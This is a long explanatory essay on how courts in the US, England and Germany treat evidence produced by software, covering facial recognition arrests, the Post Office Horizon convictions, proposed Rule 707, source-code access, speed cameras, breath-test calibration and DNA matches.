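The starting 27% comes from the earlier example in which the software always returned its top candidate. After the face search, the witness's choice barely changes the chance that the suspect is guilty. A detective who assumes the line-up is as informative as usual will think she has a fairly strong case when the suspect is probably innocent.

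Such a line-up still has some value. A teller who spoke to the culprit may remember his height, voice or a scar that the camera missed, and if she firmly rejects Marsh, the detective has good reason to doubt the match. The line-up adds least when the witness has seen only the footage, as in Williams's case.

American courts sometimes give these line-ups weight. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff after a facial recognition match and a line-up in which the victim picked her photograph. She sued the detective and lost in August 2025. The federal judge found the arrest troubling but concluded that Woodruff hadn't shown that the detective lacked probable cause. Such rulings limit how much *Osorio* can achieve, since police could satisfy a rule against relying on "uncorroborated" matches with a witness who repeats the software's mistake.

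### Rules against arresting on a match alone

Many police forces already forbid such arrests. Police policies in Florence and Jacksonville Beach allowed a match to be used only as a lead, so the officers in both cases allegedly broke their own departments' rules. At least twenty US jurisdictions, including San Francisco and Boston, have banned police use of the technology, according to the ACLU. Maine, Maryland, Massachusetts and Montana restrict it by law. Indiana, like Detroit, forbids an arrest based only on a match followed by a line-up. In New Jersey, a legislative committee has approved a bill to limit the use of matches in arrest warrants.

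| Rule | What it forbids | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Typical police policy | Action based on a match alone | Usually internal discipline |
| Detroit settlement | An arrest based on a match alone, or on a match and a line-up | A federal court can order the city to comply |
| Virginia statute | Using a match in a warrant application to establish probable cause | Criminal penalties for some misuse by software operators |
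| Fourth Amendment | An arrest without probable cause | Damages, or the exclusion of evidence |

A policy alone gives the arrested person little legal recourse. Under a 2025 model policy from the Kentucky League of Cities, a breach can lead only to internal discipline or criminal charges. Osorio therefore had to show that Kilmer violated the Constitution, not just his department's rules. Another model policy, from the Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet, requires police forces to use algorithms that NIST has evaluated and to set a minimum accuracy for every demographic group, but it leaves the percentage blank for each force to fill in.

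Virginia's rule stops a judge from counting the match as evidence, but it may also keep her from learning where the suspect's name came from. If she reads that a witness picked him from a line-up, she may mistake this for independent evidence. A rule would avoid this problem if it required police to disclose the match and to show probable cause without relying on it or on any line-up that followed it.

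Courts can also exclude evidence that police found through an invalid warrant. After a killing in Cleveland in February 2024, police thought a man on a shop's camera resembled the gunman. Detective Michael Legg cited the man's "build, hair style, clothing and walking characteristics", according to Techdirt's *Ohio Judge*. A state intelligence group searched for the man's face with Clearview AI software, which led police to Qeyeon Tolbert. Police then obtained a search warrant without disclosing the face search, according to the ACLU of Ohio.

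The trial judge found that the application didn't establish probable cause, and the state appealed. The software could at most identify Tolbert as the man in the shop. As with the fake card in Fargo, it couldn't show that the man in the picture had committed the crime. Police based that conclusion on their own impression of how two figures looked and walked.

Excluding evidence does not help someone like Dillon, because police found no evidence against him to exclude. Innocent people have to sue for damages, which takes years and may fail if the officer has qualified immunity. Fan (2025) argues in *Suspecting with Data* that scholars have focused too much on whether such searches are constitutional. She proposes using the rules of evidence to reduce wrongful arrests and counter the "mystique of machine infallibility".

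### Immigration officers

Immigration officers can often arrest people without asking a judge first, and in those cases the warrant application offers no protection. Since 2025, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers have used a phone app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people they stop and compare their faces with government records.

In October 2025 Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said that, according to ICE officials, the agency treats an apparent match in the app as a "definitive" determination of someone's status, and an officer may ignore a birth certificate showing the person is an American citizen. If this is accurate, ICE has made a policy of the mistake in Reno, where an officer trusted a match over Killinger's identity documents.

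The Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, calls the app a lawful tool for verifying identity and immigration status. It says the app uses a deliberately high matching threshold and searches only limited immigration data. But a high threshold can't correct an outdated record, so an officer could correctly identify a woman who recently became a citizen and still wrongly conclude she is in the country illegally.

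False matches also seem to happen in practice. In one case, officers scanned a detained woman's face twice, and the app returned two different names, both wrong. If they had scanned her only once, they might have had no reason to doubt the first name.

### An arrest in Britain

British police don't need a warrant for most arrests, but they must have reasonable grounds to suspect the person and to think the arrest necessary. In January 2026, Thames Valley Police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer in Southampton, for a burglary in Milton Keynes, about 100 miles away. Face recognition software had matched him to a man in security footage. Officers released him after nearly ten hours.

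The force apologised for the distress but defended the arrest, saying officers had made their own visual assessment after the match. But even a careful comparison of the two faces couldn't establish whether Choudhury had been in Milton Keynes.

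## How can a defendant test evidence produced by software?

If prosecutors charge Daniel Marsh, his lawyer can challenge the *admissibility* of the face match by asking the judge to keep it from the jury. If the judge lets it in, the lawyer can challenge its *weight* by arguing that it proves little. For either argument, she needs to know how the software works and when it fails, and usually only its maker or the prosecution has that information.

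Much therefore depends on who has to prove that the software worked. English courts presume that it did, and the Post Office relied on this presumption when it prosecuted hundreds of innocent people.

### The English presumption

England once had a stricter rule. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a document produced by a computer to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. They also had to show that there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use of the computer had made the document inaccurate.

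The requirement to show that a computer was working properly was easy to satisfy in practice. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords let a store detective who was familiar with a shop's tills vouch for their records. She was not a computer expert and could hardly have found a software bug.

The Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, concluded in 1997 that section 69 served "no useful purpose" and recommended repealing it. The amount of computer evidence was growing, and prosecutors found the rule burdensome. Stephen Mason, who co-edits a legal textbook on electronic evidence, notes that the Crown Prosecution Service and the Post Office both wanted the repeal. The repeal took effect in 2000, after which courts applied an older presumption that machines were in working order.

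A defendant can rebut the presumption that a computer was operating correctly by producing evidence that it may have malfunctioned. The prosecution must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that the computer was reliable. The Law Commission asked how realistic it was to expect such evidence from a defendant "without any knowledge of the working of the machine", as quoted in *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly* (Bentham's Gaze). It thought courts would require very little evidence from defendants who could not be expected to produce more.

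### What the Post Office withheld

The Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches in 2000. Horizon recorded every transaction and calculated how much cash and stock a branch should hold. If a branch had less, its subpostmaster had to pay the difference, even if they couldn't explain it. Subpostmasters could phone a helpline, but the Post Office treated even disputed shortfalls as undisputed debts. Some borrowed money to pay. Others falsified their accounts to hide shortfalls they couldn't afford, which was itself a crime.

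An auditor could count the cash in the safe, but only Horizon's records showed how much should have been there. So even a careful audit couldn't reveal whether money was missing or the software had miscalculated.

Fujitsu kept reports of individual faults and a log of known errors, and the Post Office had a contractual right to see both. According to the Court of Appeal's *Josephine Hamilton & Others v Post Office Limited* (2021), there is no sign that any of the 42 people in that case received the reports or the log when they were prosecuted. Fujitsu could also change a branch's data without the subpostmaster's knowledge, a fact that became public only when hundreds of subpostmasters sued the Post Office.

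In August 2010, a senior Post Office manager, Rod Ismay, wrote an internal report defending Horizon. He warned that the Post Office would have to disclose any independent investigation in court, and that if the Post Office seemed to doubt its own system, all its prosecutions "would have to be stayed". His report also cited successful prosecutions as support for Horizon. This was circular, because the Post Office had won those cases by insisting that Horizon was reliable.

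As with Canada's screening of airline passengers, even a low error rate can produce many false accusations. If 10,000 branches each submit 12 statements a year, and a bug creates a false shortfall in one statement in 10,000, the system will produce 12 false shortfalls a year. The Post Office could truthfully have called such a system robust, but that description would have been of little use to a court.

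### When is a conviction unsafe?

In December 2019, the High Court judge Peter Fraser found that bugs in Horizon could have caused apparent shortfalls. The Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, then sent 42 convictions to the Court of Appeal. In April 2021, the court quashed 39 of them.

The court defined a "Horizon case" as one in which Horizon's data was essential to the prosecution and there was no independent evidence of an actual loss. It upheld the convictions in the three other cases because it found that Horizon's reliability was not essential to them.

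The 39 succeeded on two grounds. First, they could not have had a fair trial. The Post Office had a duty to investigate reasonable lines of enquiry and to disclose anything that might undermine its case, but it did neither adequately, so the defendants couldn't effectively challenge the data on which the prosecutions depended. Second, these failures were so serious that prosecuting the defendants at all was "an affront to the conscience of the court". The Court of Appeal found that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof by treating a shortfall shown by an unreliable system as a certain loss and leaving the accused to disprove it.

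This reasoning also protected people who had pleaded guilty. None of them had to show that a particular bug had caused a particular shortfall, which few could have done years later.

The court relied on Horizon's known problems and on the Post Office's failure to disclose them, so the ruling doesn't establish that every conviction based only on software is unsafe. A defendant could not make the same argument if the prosecutor had disclosed everything and the software had then withstood a real challenge.

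Case-by-case appeals were slow, and by early 2024 the courts had quashed only about a hundred convictions. Parliament then passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024, which quashed most of the rest in England, Wales and Northern Ireland on 24 May that year. Scotland passed its own law. The UK Act covers offences such as theft and false accounting in branches that were using Horizon at the time. It applies whether or not Horizon's data was essential to the case, so it probably cleared some guilty people too. Ministers accepted this in order to clear people quickly, but required them to sign a statement of innocence before they could claim compensation. The Act excludes convictions the Court of Appeal had already upheld, so it did not help the three people who lost in *Hamilton*.

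### Should England drop the presumption?

In May 2022, a justice minister told the UK Parliament that the government had no plans to review the presumption, because it applied widely and defendants could rebut it. The next government reopened the question in January 2025 with a call for evidence, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025).

The main argument for keeping the presumption is that trials would become slower and more expensive if prosecutors had to prove every time that computer evidence was accurate, often when nobody disputes it. Such evidence appears in a large share of prosecutions, including many driving cases, and most of it is accurate.

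The argument against presuming that a computer worked correctly is that the people who most need to rebut the presumption usually can't. Bentham's Gaze, a blog on information security, argues that every computer system contains bugs and that some of them look like normal operation. A defendant who doesn't know that fault records exist can't ask for them.

Disclosure was only part of the problem in the Post Office cases. Prosecutors already had to hand over material that undermined their case, and a defender of the presumption could argue that honest disclosure would have given subpostmasters the evidence they needed. But the presumption allows a prosecutor to stay silent about the software and still win. If the Post Office had needed to prove that Horizon was reliable, it would have had to produce the records or risk losing.

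Bentham's Gaze supports a compromise that the barrister Paul Marshall and others devised. It would apply when someone challenges computer evidence on reasonable grounds and its reliability matters to the outcome.

| | Who must show what | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Section 69 (until 2000) | The party relying on the document shows that the computer worked properly | Courts accepted assurances from people who couldn't have found a bug |
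| Presumption (since 2000) | The defendant first produces evidence of a possible malfunction | The prosecution or a company usually holds that evidence |
| Marshall's proposal | The parties disclose error logs, audits and records of changes, then examine the system more closely if these reveal problems | The defendant still needs reasonable grounds for the challenge |

Well-run organisations keep such records anyway, so the first stage should be cheap. But a court would have to interpret "reasonable grounds" generously, because a subpostmaster who can say only that he didn't take the money and can't explain the figures has no technical grounds.

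The UK government suggested limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of an algorithm. The reform would not cover text messages, photographs or breathalyser readings, which the government treated as evidence that a device merely records. It would probably cover Marsh's face match but not the still from the bank's camera. The distinction is less clear for a breathalyser, because it also uses software to calculate its result.

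The call closed in April 2025. The government promised to publish a summary of the responses but apparently has not yet done so, and the presumption remains in force.

### The Capture appeals

Before Horizon, some branches used a simpler accounting program called Capture, which the Post Office introduced in 1992. Kroll, an investigations firm the government hired in 2024, found a reasonable likelihood that Capture could create shortfalls. The 2024 Act that quashed Horizon convictions doesn't cover Capture, so each person convicted in a Capture case must go through the Criminal Cases Review Commission (CCRC) or appeal directly.

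Patricia Owen, who managed a Post Office branch near Canterbury, denied stealing money, but a jury convicted her in June 1998. She died in 2003. Her solicitors had commissioned an expert report that identified faults in Capture, the Post Office's accounting software, that users wouldn't necessarily notice. Coast FM's *Appeal court delay for first Capture case as Post Office requests extension* (2025) says the Post Office received the report but the jury may never have. If the Post Office did receive it, it had a warning about Capture before it introduced Horizon.

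Section 69, which formally required proof that the computer worked, was still in force at Owen's trial, and she was convicted anyway. Simply restoring the rule might therefore achieve little.

The CCRC referred Owen's case to the Court of Appeal in October 2025. In March 2026 it referred the case of Stephen Marston, a former subpostmaster in Bury. It has also referred the case of Gareth Snow, whose prosecution relied on another system, APT. By March it had received 37 applications from people convicted before Horizon. It had rejected eight and was still reviewing 25. A third Capture referral followed in November, according to a Justice Gap headline listed in NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News*.

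Flinders reports in *Post Office to contest Capture conviction appeal despite chairman support* that the Post Office is contesting the appeals of Owen, Marston and Snow. Its chairman, Nigel Railton, had told MPs in January that Parliament should overturn all the Capture convictions together. Railton wrote in a letter, published as the Post Office's *Capture convictions* (2026), that the company has a duty as the former prosecutor to address the legal and factual issues in each appeal, and that no court has yet examined Capture. The Horizon Compensation Advisory Board complained in *Post Office Objections to Appeals Against Convictions* (2026) that opposing the appeals gives the public entirely the wrong impression.

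The parties were due to have their papers ready by October 2026, but the presiding judge thought a hearing unlikely before 2027, according to Post Office Scandal's *Court of Appeal Capture (and APT) directions hearing*. If the court follows *Hamilton*, the outcome will depend largely on whether Capture's figures were essential to each prosecution and what the Post Office knew about the software's faults.

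### Proposed Rule 707 in the United States

American federal courts already test expert evidence under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The party offering an expert must show the court that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts, and uses reliable methods that the expert applied reliably.

The rule applies when an expert uses AI to reach a conclusion, but it may not apply when a party offers the AI's output without an expert. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives the example of a witness who merely "pressed the button" on a face recognition system and does not know how it works. Such a witness could present the match to a jury without anyone showing that the software is reliable.

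The committee, which Judge Jesse Furman chairs, proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. It published a first version for comment in August 2025 and redrafted it in May 2026. Both versions would require evidence produced by software to meet Rule 702's four requirements if the same evidence from a human expert would have to meet them.

| | August 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence covered | "Machine-generated" evidence | Products of artificial intelligence |
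| Is an expert needed? | Not expressly | Ordinarily, unless exceptional circumstances allow other proof |
| Notice to the other side | Not required | Required, early enough for a fair response |
| Exempt | Simple scientific instruments | Facts a court may accept without proof |

The changes respond to objections from commenters, most of whom thought "machine-generated" was too broad. Some asked for a notice requirement. Some thought AI evidence should never be admissible without an expert, while others argued that unbiased validation tests could be enough. A few thought the rule was premature because they saw no problem yet. The ACLU and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties already present AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

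The draft's explanatory note would help Marsh more than the rule's general wording. It advises judges to ask whether anyone has tested the system in conditions similar to those of the case. A low error rate on sharp mugshots would therefore not justify a match from a blurred still. Judges should also consider whether independent evaluators can access the system. If nobody can explain how it reaches its results, judges should usually exclude the evidence unless validation studies show a low error rate.

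On 7 May 2026, the committee decided not to publish the redraft for comment yet. It planned to consult technology experts at its October meeting, partly to find out whether a rule is needed. The redraft must go through another round of public comment before it can become law. Even if the committee had settled on a text in October, the rule would probably not have taken effect until December 2029 under the usual timetable.

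The rule also may not cover a program that adds up transactions, as Horizon did, because it defines AI as a system that makes "predictions, recommendations or decisions". And it would not apply when a detective asks for an arrest warrant, because federal evidence rules don't govern that stage.

### Can anyone cross-examine a machine?

Two older American rules protect defendants against statements by people who don't come to court. The *hearsay rule* generally keeps out such statements if a party offers them to prove what they assert. The Sixth Amendment gives defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them. The usual remedy under both rules is to bring the person to court for cross-examination.

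American courts have mostly held that neither the hearsay rule nor the Confrontation Clause covers what a machine produces by itself. The federal hearsay rule defines a statement as something a *person* asserts, so in *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015) a federal appeals court held that a map pin Google Earth had placed automatically from coordinates wasn't hearsay. But laboratory analysts must normally testify about their own reports. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors can't avoid this by having another expert relay an absent analyst's findings as the basis for his own opinion.

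The law professor Jeffrey Bellin has proposed applying the hearsay rule to AI evidence as well. The idea is appealing because a jury can't watch software being questioned, just as it can't watch an absent witness being questioned. But Furman thinks the rule probably doesn't fit, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

Treating output as hearsay would be stricter than Rule 707 because it would exclude the output by default. But one of the exceptions to the hearsay rule admits records that a business routinely keeps, unless the other side shows that they are untrustworthy. Horizon's accounts would probably have qualified, so the subpostmasters would again have had to prove a fault they couldn't see.

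England has a partial solution. Under section 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003, if a machine's output depends on information that a person supplied, the party relying on the output must prove that the information was accurate. This would have helped in a case like Fargo, where the photograph came from a fake identity card, but it doesn't help if the input was correct and the software was wrong.

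The defence can still question the software's developer. New York's highest court considered this enough in *People v. Wakefield* (2022), a murder case in which the program TrueAllele had linked the defendant to DNA. Mark Perlin, who created the program, had testified, and the court held that the defendant had no separate right to confront its source code. But if the program contained a bug that Perlin didn't know about, he could have answered every question honestly without revealing it.

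The legal scholar Andrea Roth argued in 2017 that courts should look for other ways to test a machine's credibility, such as letting the defence run the software before trial. The defence could then repeat the analysis with one assumption changed, which is impossible with a human witness. With access to STRmix, for example, Hillary's lawyers could have checked Perlin's claim about its noise setting.

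### Access to the code

In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court let a defendant examine the source code of TrueAllele, a DNA analysis program. Prosecutors had charged Corey Pickett with murder after a shooting in Jersey City. The state laboratory couldn't fully interpret the mixed DNA on items the police had recovered, but TrueAllele's analysis linked Pickett to it. He asked for the code so that his experts could check it before the judge decided whether the jury should hear the result.

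TrueAllele's maker, Cybergenetics, objected that the code was a trade secret. It offered to let an expert read about 170,000 lines of code under supervision, taking only handwritten notes, with a $1 million liability if any of it leaked. A defence expert estimated that a review on those terms would take about eight and a half years.

The prosecution argued that validation studies had already shown that the program worked. The court replied that a test can show that a program performs well on the samples used, but not that its code does what its developers intended. Reviewers of another program, used by New York City's laboratory, had found a function in its code that discarded some of the data. The laboratory had not disclosed this function.

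The court solved the trade-secret problem with a *protective order*, which lets the defence's experts examine the code but forbids them to reveal it. When deciding whether to grant access, judges should consider how specific the request is, how well an order could protect the company, and whether the defence has a rational basis for the request, supported where possible by an expert. The EU's Court of Justice later took a similar approach to trade secrets in credit scoring.

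Other courts have been less willing to order disclosure. In 2015, a California appeals court refused another murder defendant access to TrueAllele's code because he hadn't shown that he needed it to test the program. The courts disagree partly about what a defendant can know before he sees the code. If he must identify a likely error first, he faces the same difficulty as a subpostmaster under the English presumption.

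### Access to the face search

Two years after *Pickett*, the same New Jersey court extended this reasoning to face recognition in *State v. Arteaga* (2023). After an armed robbery in 2019, New Jersey detectives sent security footage to the New York police, whose software returned Francisco Arteaga as a possible match. Two witnesses then picked his photograph from line-ups.

Prosecutors planned to rely on the witnesses rather than the match, so a rule about admitting AI evidence would not have helped Arteaga. But his photograph was in the line-ups because of the match. The court held that he was entitled to information about the search, because it could help him challenge the investigation or suggest that someone else was guilty. American prosecutors have a constitutional duty to disclose evidence that favours the defence.

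The order included the software's maker and error rates, any changes to the image, the other candidates and the analyst's qualifications. For Marsh, these details would probably be more useful than the code of a neural network that nobody can fully explain. The candidate list might include a man who lives near the bank and has a record of cheque fraud, and the record of the search would show whether the software used a threshold. Horizon's error log would have helped subpostmasters more than its source code. German drivers have also asked for the raw data behind speed-camera readings.

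Both rulings bind only courts in New Jersey. A right to these records also does little for a defendant who doesn't know they exist. The warrant application in Osorio's case, for example, didn't mention face recognition. A rule that required police to disclose every face recognition search automatically would help more defendants than one that required defendants to ask.

Many defendants also plead guilty before anyone tests the evidence. Marston spent about £23,000 of his savings covering shortfalls in his accounts and inflated his cash figures to hide the remaining shortfalls. His advisers told him a guilty plea could keep him out of prison. According to the CCRC, he believed Capture was reliable and assumed the errors were his own.

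## Do courts already convict on a machine's result alone?

Courts routinely convict on a machine's result alone. A German judge may find a driver guilty of speeding on a camera's reading, American drivers lose their licences over a breath test, and an English jury may convict a defendant of robbery because his DNA matches a trace from the scene. But courts accept these results only on certain conditions, mostly about the device's testing and calibration. American courts have excluded tens of thousands of breath tests that did not meet those conditions, without asking whether any particular reading was wrong.

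### Germany's standardised measurement

Speeding in Germany is normally a regulatory offence that leads to a fine and sometimes a driving ban. Local judges handle a huge number of cases, so in the 1990s the Federal Court of Justice, the country's highest criminal court, ruled that they need not examine how each camera works. They may rely on a *standardised measurement procedure*, in which rules fix the conditions and steps so that the same circumstances should produce the same result.

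A reading normally qualifies if the national metrology institute, the PTB, has approved that type of camera, the individual camera has a valid calibration, and the operator followed the manual. The judge then deducts a tolerance, usually 3 km/h for speeds up to 100 km/h and 3% above that. If the camera shows 80 km/h in a 50 km/h zone, the judge fines the driver for driving at 77 km/h. The judgment needs to state only the procedure, the deduction and the resulting speed.

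The Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2023) explains that a judge has to look further only if there are concrete signs of an error. A driver who merely insists that the camera was wrong won't get an expert. He needs something specific, such as a second vehicle in the photograph, a departure from the manual, or a passenger who looked at the speedometer when the camera flashed. Heute's *44 km/h zu schnell auf Autobahn* (2026) reports that an Austrian court was similarly strict with a driver who suggested that the laser might have measured the car beside him.

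In approval tests of the Traffistar S 350, a laser camera made by Jenoptik, the PTB took 21,121 readings at its reference sites and found no error above the permitted limit. If those readings were independent and typical of real roads, the true rate of excessive errors would very probably be below about one in 7,000. A constitutional case in Saarland, a small state on the French border, dealt with whether test sites are typical of real roads.

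### A reading that nobody could check

In June 2016, a Traffistar speed camera recorded a driver in the Saarland town of Friedrichsthal at 27 km/h over the limit, after the tolerance deduction. The authority fined him €100. He admitted that he had been driving but disputed the speed. His expert couldn't check it because the camera doesn't keep its *raw data*, the individual measurements from which it calculates a speed. The local judge refused to appoint a court expert, and the appeal court agreed, because the driver hadn't pointed to a concrete error. He replied that he couldn't find one without the data.

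The state's constitutional court, the Verfassungsgerichtshof des Saarlandes (2019), set his conviction aside. It accepted that the Traffistar was a standardised procedure, that the PTB had tested it carefully and that errors were extremely rare. But it reasoned that if a judge may trust a reading without examining it, the defence must be free to look for reasons to doubt it. It held that a reading can't support a conviction if the camera stored no raw data and the driver objects, even if he gives no detailed reasons.

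The PTB had told the court that raw data would be useless. It said the camera measures each vehicle's speed many times, sometimes a hundred or more, and gives a reading only if the results agree, so a recalculation would only confirm the software's arithmetic. Two other experts disagreed, saying that raw data from several measurements would let them model how the camera behaves and recognise gross errors, including ones caused by conditions nobody had thought of during approval. Later testing couldn't replace this, because no one could recreate the traffic and weather of that afternoon.

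The court compared the camera with a laboratory, which would not be allowed to destroy a blood or DNA sample straight after the analysis just because such analyses are almost always right. In Verfassungsblog's *Rechtsstaat sticht Software* (2019), Jan Mysegades drew from the ruling the broader principle that if the state uses software to prove guilt, the court, the accused and interested citizens must be able to follow its result in the individual case.

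### Data that exist and data that don't

The Federal Constitutional Court took a narrower approach in November 2020. It approved the standardised procedure, partly because there are so many speeding cases and a fine is less serious than a criminal punishment. But it ruled that a driver may demand information that the authority keeps outside the case file. The driver must specify the information, which must relate to the alleged offence and be recognisably relevant to the defence.

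This right has helped some drivers. The state constitutional court, the Verfassungsgerichtshof Baden-Württemberg (2023), set aside a conviction as unfair after a driver couldn't obtain documents and measurement data. But in October 2026 a Cologne court refused to release a camera's full series of measurements, according to Burhoff's *OWi I* post of November 2026. The PTB argues in *Der Erkenntniswert von Statistikdatei, gesamter Messreihe und Annullationsrate in der amtlichen Geschwindigkeitsüberwachung* that other vehicles' readings can't help anyone check a single reading. That is hard to reconcile with evidence in Saarland, where two experts said they needed several measurements to judge one.

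The 2020 ruling concerned existing data, so it didn't help drivers whose cameras had stored none. In 2023, the Bundesverfassungsgericht declined to hear one such driver's case. A Leivtec XV3 camera had recorded him at 22 km/h over the limit, and he argued that authorities should use only cameras that keep raw data. The court said he was asking the state to create evidence, not to share what it had, and that he hadn't adequately explained why the constitution required this. Nearly all the appeal courts had already ruled that authorities had no such duty.

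The Leivtec had official approval, but tests after his conviction found that it could misread speeds. In 2021, appeal courts stopped treating it as a standardised procedure. His lawyers argued that experts could have noticed the fault sooner if the camera had kept its raw data.

For several years, a driver could be convicted in North Rhine-Westphalia on a Traffistar speed camera reading that would not have been enough in Saarland. One woman there, fined €80 on such a reading, relied on the Saarland ruling, but the Cologne appeal court thought the ruling's requirements excessive for mass traffic offences. The state's constitutional court, the Verfassungsgerichtshof Nordrhein-Westfalen (2025), then rejected her complaint because she hadn't raised the missing data in the correct form on appeal.

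The Federal Court of Justice ended this difference on 2 July 2026 by holding that judges may use a reading even if the camera stored no raw data. In August, the Saarbrücken appeal court declared that the 2019 ruling no longer bound Saarland's courts. Burhoff (2026), in *OWi I*, a blog by a former appeal judge, objects that the issue was whether a driver can still check a measurement that judges may presume correct, not whether the state must create new evidence. Burhoff still concludes that there is no longer any point in defending a case on this ground.

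The objection is strong. A driver must now identify a concrete error, even though the camera may have discarded the data that could reveal it. The subpostmasters in the Horizon cases faced a similar demand, but the fault records existed, so an appeal court could eventually see them.

### When calibration fails

The US Supreme Court had reached a similar result for breath tests in *California v. Trombetta* (1984). It held that police did not have to preserve a driver's breath sample, partly because the driver could challenge the result in other ways, such as by examining the device's calibration. That makes honest calibration records very important.

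American states make it an offence to drive with more than a fixed amount of alcohol in the body, usually 0.08%, however well the person drives. A valid reading can therefore prove the main element of the offence by itself. In *State v. Chun* (2008), the New Jersey Supreme Court accepted one breath-testing device, the Alcotest 7110, on detailed conditions. Experts had examined its source code and found an error that could distort the result if a driver gave a third sample. The device analyses each of two breath samples in two ways, and the four results must agree closely. An officer must also watch the driver for 20 minutes before the test, so that alcohol left in the mouth doesn't inflate the reading.

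To calibrate the device, a technician has it measure the vapour from an alcohol solution of known strength. The amount of alcohol in the vapour rises by about 7% for each degree Celsius the solution warms. If the solution is one degree too cold, the vapour contains less alcohol than the technician assumes, and the device will later read too high. It could report a true level of 0.075% as 0.08%. New Jersey therefore required technicians to check the temperature with a thermometer traceable to NIST's standards.

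In 2016, prosecutors charged a state police sergeant, Marc Dennis, with skipping this check on three devices and falsifying the records. He had calibrated devices in five counties, which put more than 20,000 tests in doubt. The state argued that the device's other safeguards made up for the missing check. In *State v. Cassidy* (2018), the New Jersey Supreme Court disagreed and held that results obtained without the check were inadmissible.

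The state had to prove that Eileen Cassidy's reading was reliable and couldn't, although nobody had shown that the reading was wrong. The court vacated her conviction, which rested on a guilty plea. It ordered the state to notify the other people affected so that they could seek relief, rather than quashing all their convictions at once. New Jersey prosecutors can also prove drunk driving through an officer's observations, so a conviction could survive without the reading if, for example, an officer saw that the driver couldn't stand.

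Massachusetts's Office of Alcohol Testing initially lacked adequate written procedures for calibrating a later model, the Alcotest 9510. It then withheld records of hundreds of failed calibrations from defence lawyers who were challenging the device. In *Commonwealth v. Hallinan* (2023), the state's highest court excluded results from devices that the office had certified between June 2011 and April 2019.

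About 27,000 people had pleaded guilty or lost at trial after such tests. The court did not require them to prove the office's misconduct, but they still had to apply to reopen their cases. Anyone who had pleaded guilty also had to show a reasonable probability that they would not have done so had they known about the misconduct. That is easier to show for someone who drove normally and failed only the breath test than for someone who crashed into a parked car.

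A driver in either state would have received a printout with no sign of a problem. The right to challenge calibration, on which *Trombetta* partly relied, gave drivers little protection until somebody exposed the false or missing records.

### DNA and a case to answer

Driving at 77 km/h in a 50 km/h zone is an offence in itself, but leaving DNA on a car door is not. A DNA match can prove that someone committed a crime only if the circumstances connect the DNA to the crime.

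In *R v Tsekiri* (2017), a robber had opened the door of a woman's car, and police found DNA on the handle. The main profile matched Tsekiri's, and the chance that an unrelated person's would match was about one in a billion. The Court of Appeal in England held that such a match can be a *case to answer*, meaning enough evidence for a jury to consider a conviction, even if the prosecution has nothing else. It upheld Tsekiri's conviction and listed factors for judges to consider:

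- whether there is evidence of an innocent explanation for the DNA
- whether the object was apparently connected with the crime
- how easily someone could have moved the object
- whether anything links the defendant to the area
- whether the defendant is the main contributor, if the DNA is a mixture
- whether the defendant probably touched the object or the DNA arrived indirectly

The car door meets these tests well. It was fixed to the car, and the robber had just opened it. In *R v Grant* (2008), by contrast, police had found a balaclava near the scene of a robbery, with DNA on it from Grant and at least one other person. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction because the DNA might show that he had once worn the balaclava, but not that he had worn it during the robbery. A stronger DNA match wouldn't have helped the prosecution prove when he wore it.

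A jury can still acquit a defendant who has a case to answer. But once there is a case to answer, an English jury may hold the defendant's failure to testify against him, even though an innocent man who doesn't know how his DNA reached a car door may have little to say if he testifies.

Indirect transfer of DNA does happen. In 2012, California police arrested Lukis Anderson for murder after a laboratory found his DNA on the victim's fingernails. He spent about five months in jail, although he had been in hospital, very drunk, on the night of the murder. The same paramedics had treated both men within hours of each other and had probably carried Anderson's DNA to the victim.

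Matches can also be coincidental, especially when police find the suspect by searching a database. In 1999, British police charged Raymond Easton with a burglary in Bolton because his profile matched at six genetic markers, with a reported probability of one in 37 million. Easton lived in Swindon, well over 100 miles away, and had advanced Parkinson's disease. A new test with ten markers excluded him. If police compare 1,000 crime-scene profiles with 700,000 people, they make 700 million comparisons. With a match probability of one in 37 million, they can expect about 19 coincidental matches, compared with fewer than one at a probability of one in a billion.

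### Would a face match qualify?

The table compares these results with a match like the one that led police to Daniel Marsh.

| | Speed camera | Breath test | DNA profile | Face match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity measured | Speed | Alcohol in the breath | Variants at chosen genetic markers | Similarity of two faces, on the developer's own scale |
| Known error rate | No excessive error in 21,121 approval tests of the Traffistar | Courts set limits on how far repeated readings may differ | About one in a billion for a coincidental match to a full profile, not counting laboratory mistakes | Depends on the software, threshold, image and database |
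| Calibration | Periodic official calibration | Against alcohol solutions of known strength | Laboratory controls and known samples | No physical standard, though the operator can set a threshold |
| Possibility of a retest | The camera, but not the original moment | A second breath sample, or a separate blood test soon afterwards | Yes, if some of the sample remains | Yes, but usually with the same still |
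| Innocent explanations | The camera measured another vehicle | Alcohol in the mouth | Earlier contact, indirect transfer or contamination | A lookalike, or an innocent person in the picture |

Face recognition only partly meets the condition of independent testing. NIST and Britain's National Physical Laboratory test algorithms thoroughly, but neither approves a product for use as proof of guilt. A German speed camera must also operate within the limits of its approval, whereas police may run a face search on any still image they have. The same image should at least produce the same candidate list if the software and database don't change.

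A margin for error is also hard to build into face matching. Most of a speed camera's errors are small, so deducting 3 km/h protects nearly everyone who wasn't speeding. A face match can't be slightly wrong, because Marsh either is the man in the still or isn't. The closest equivalent is a strict threshold for the similarity score, and police often search without one.

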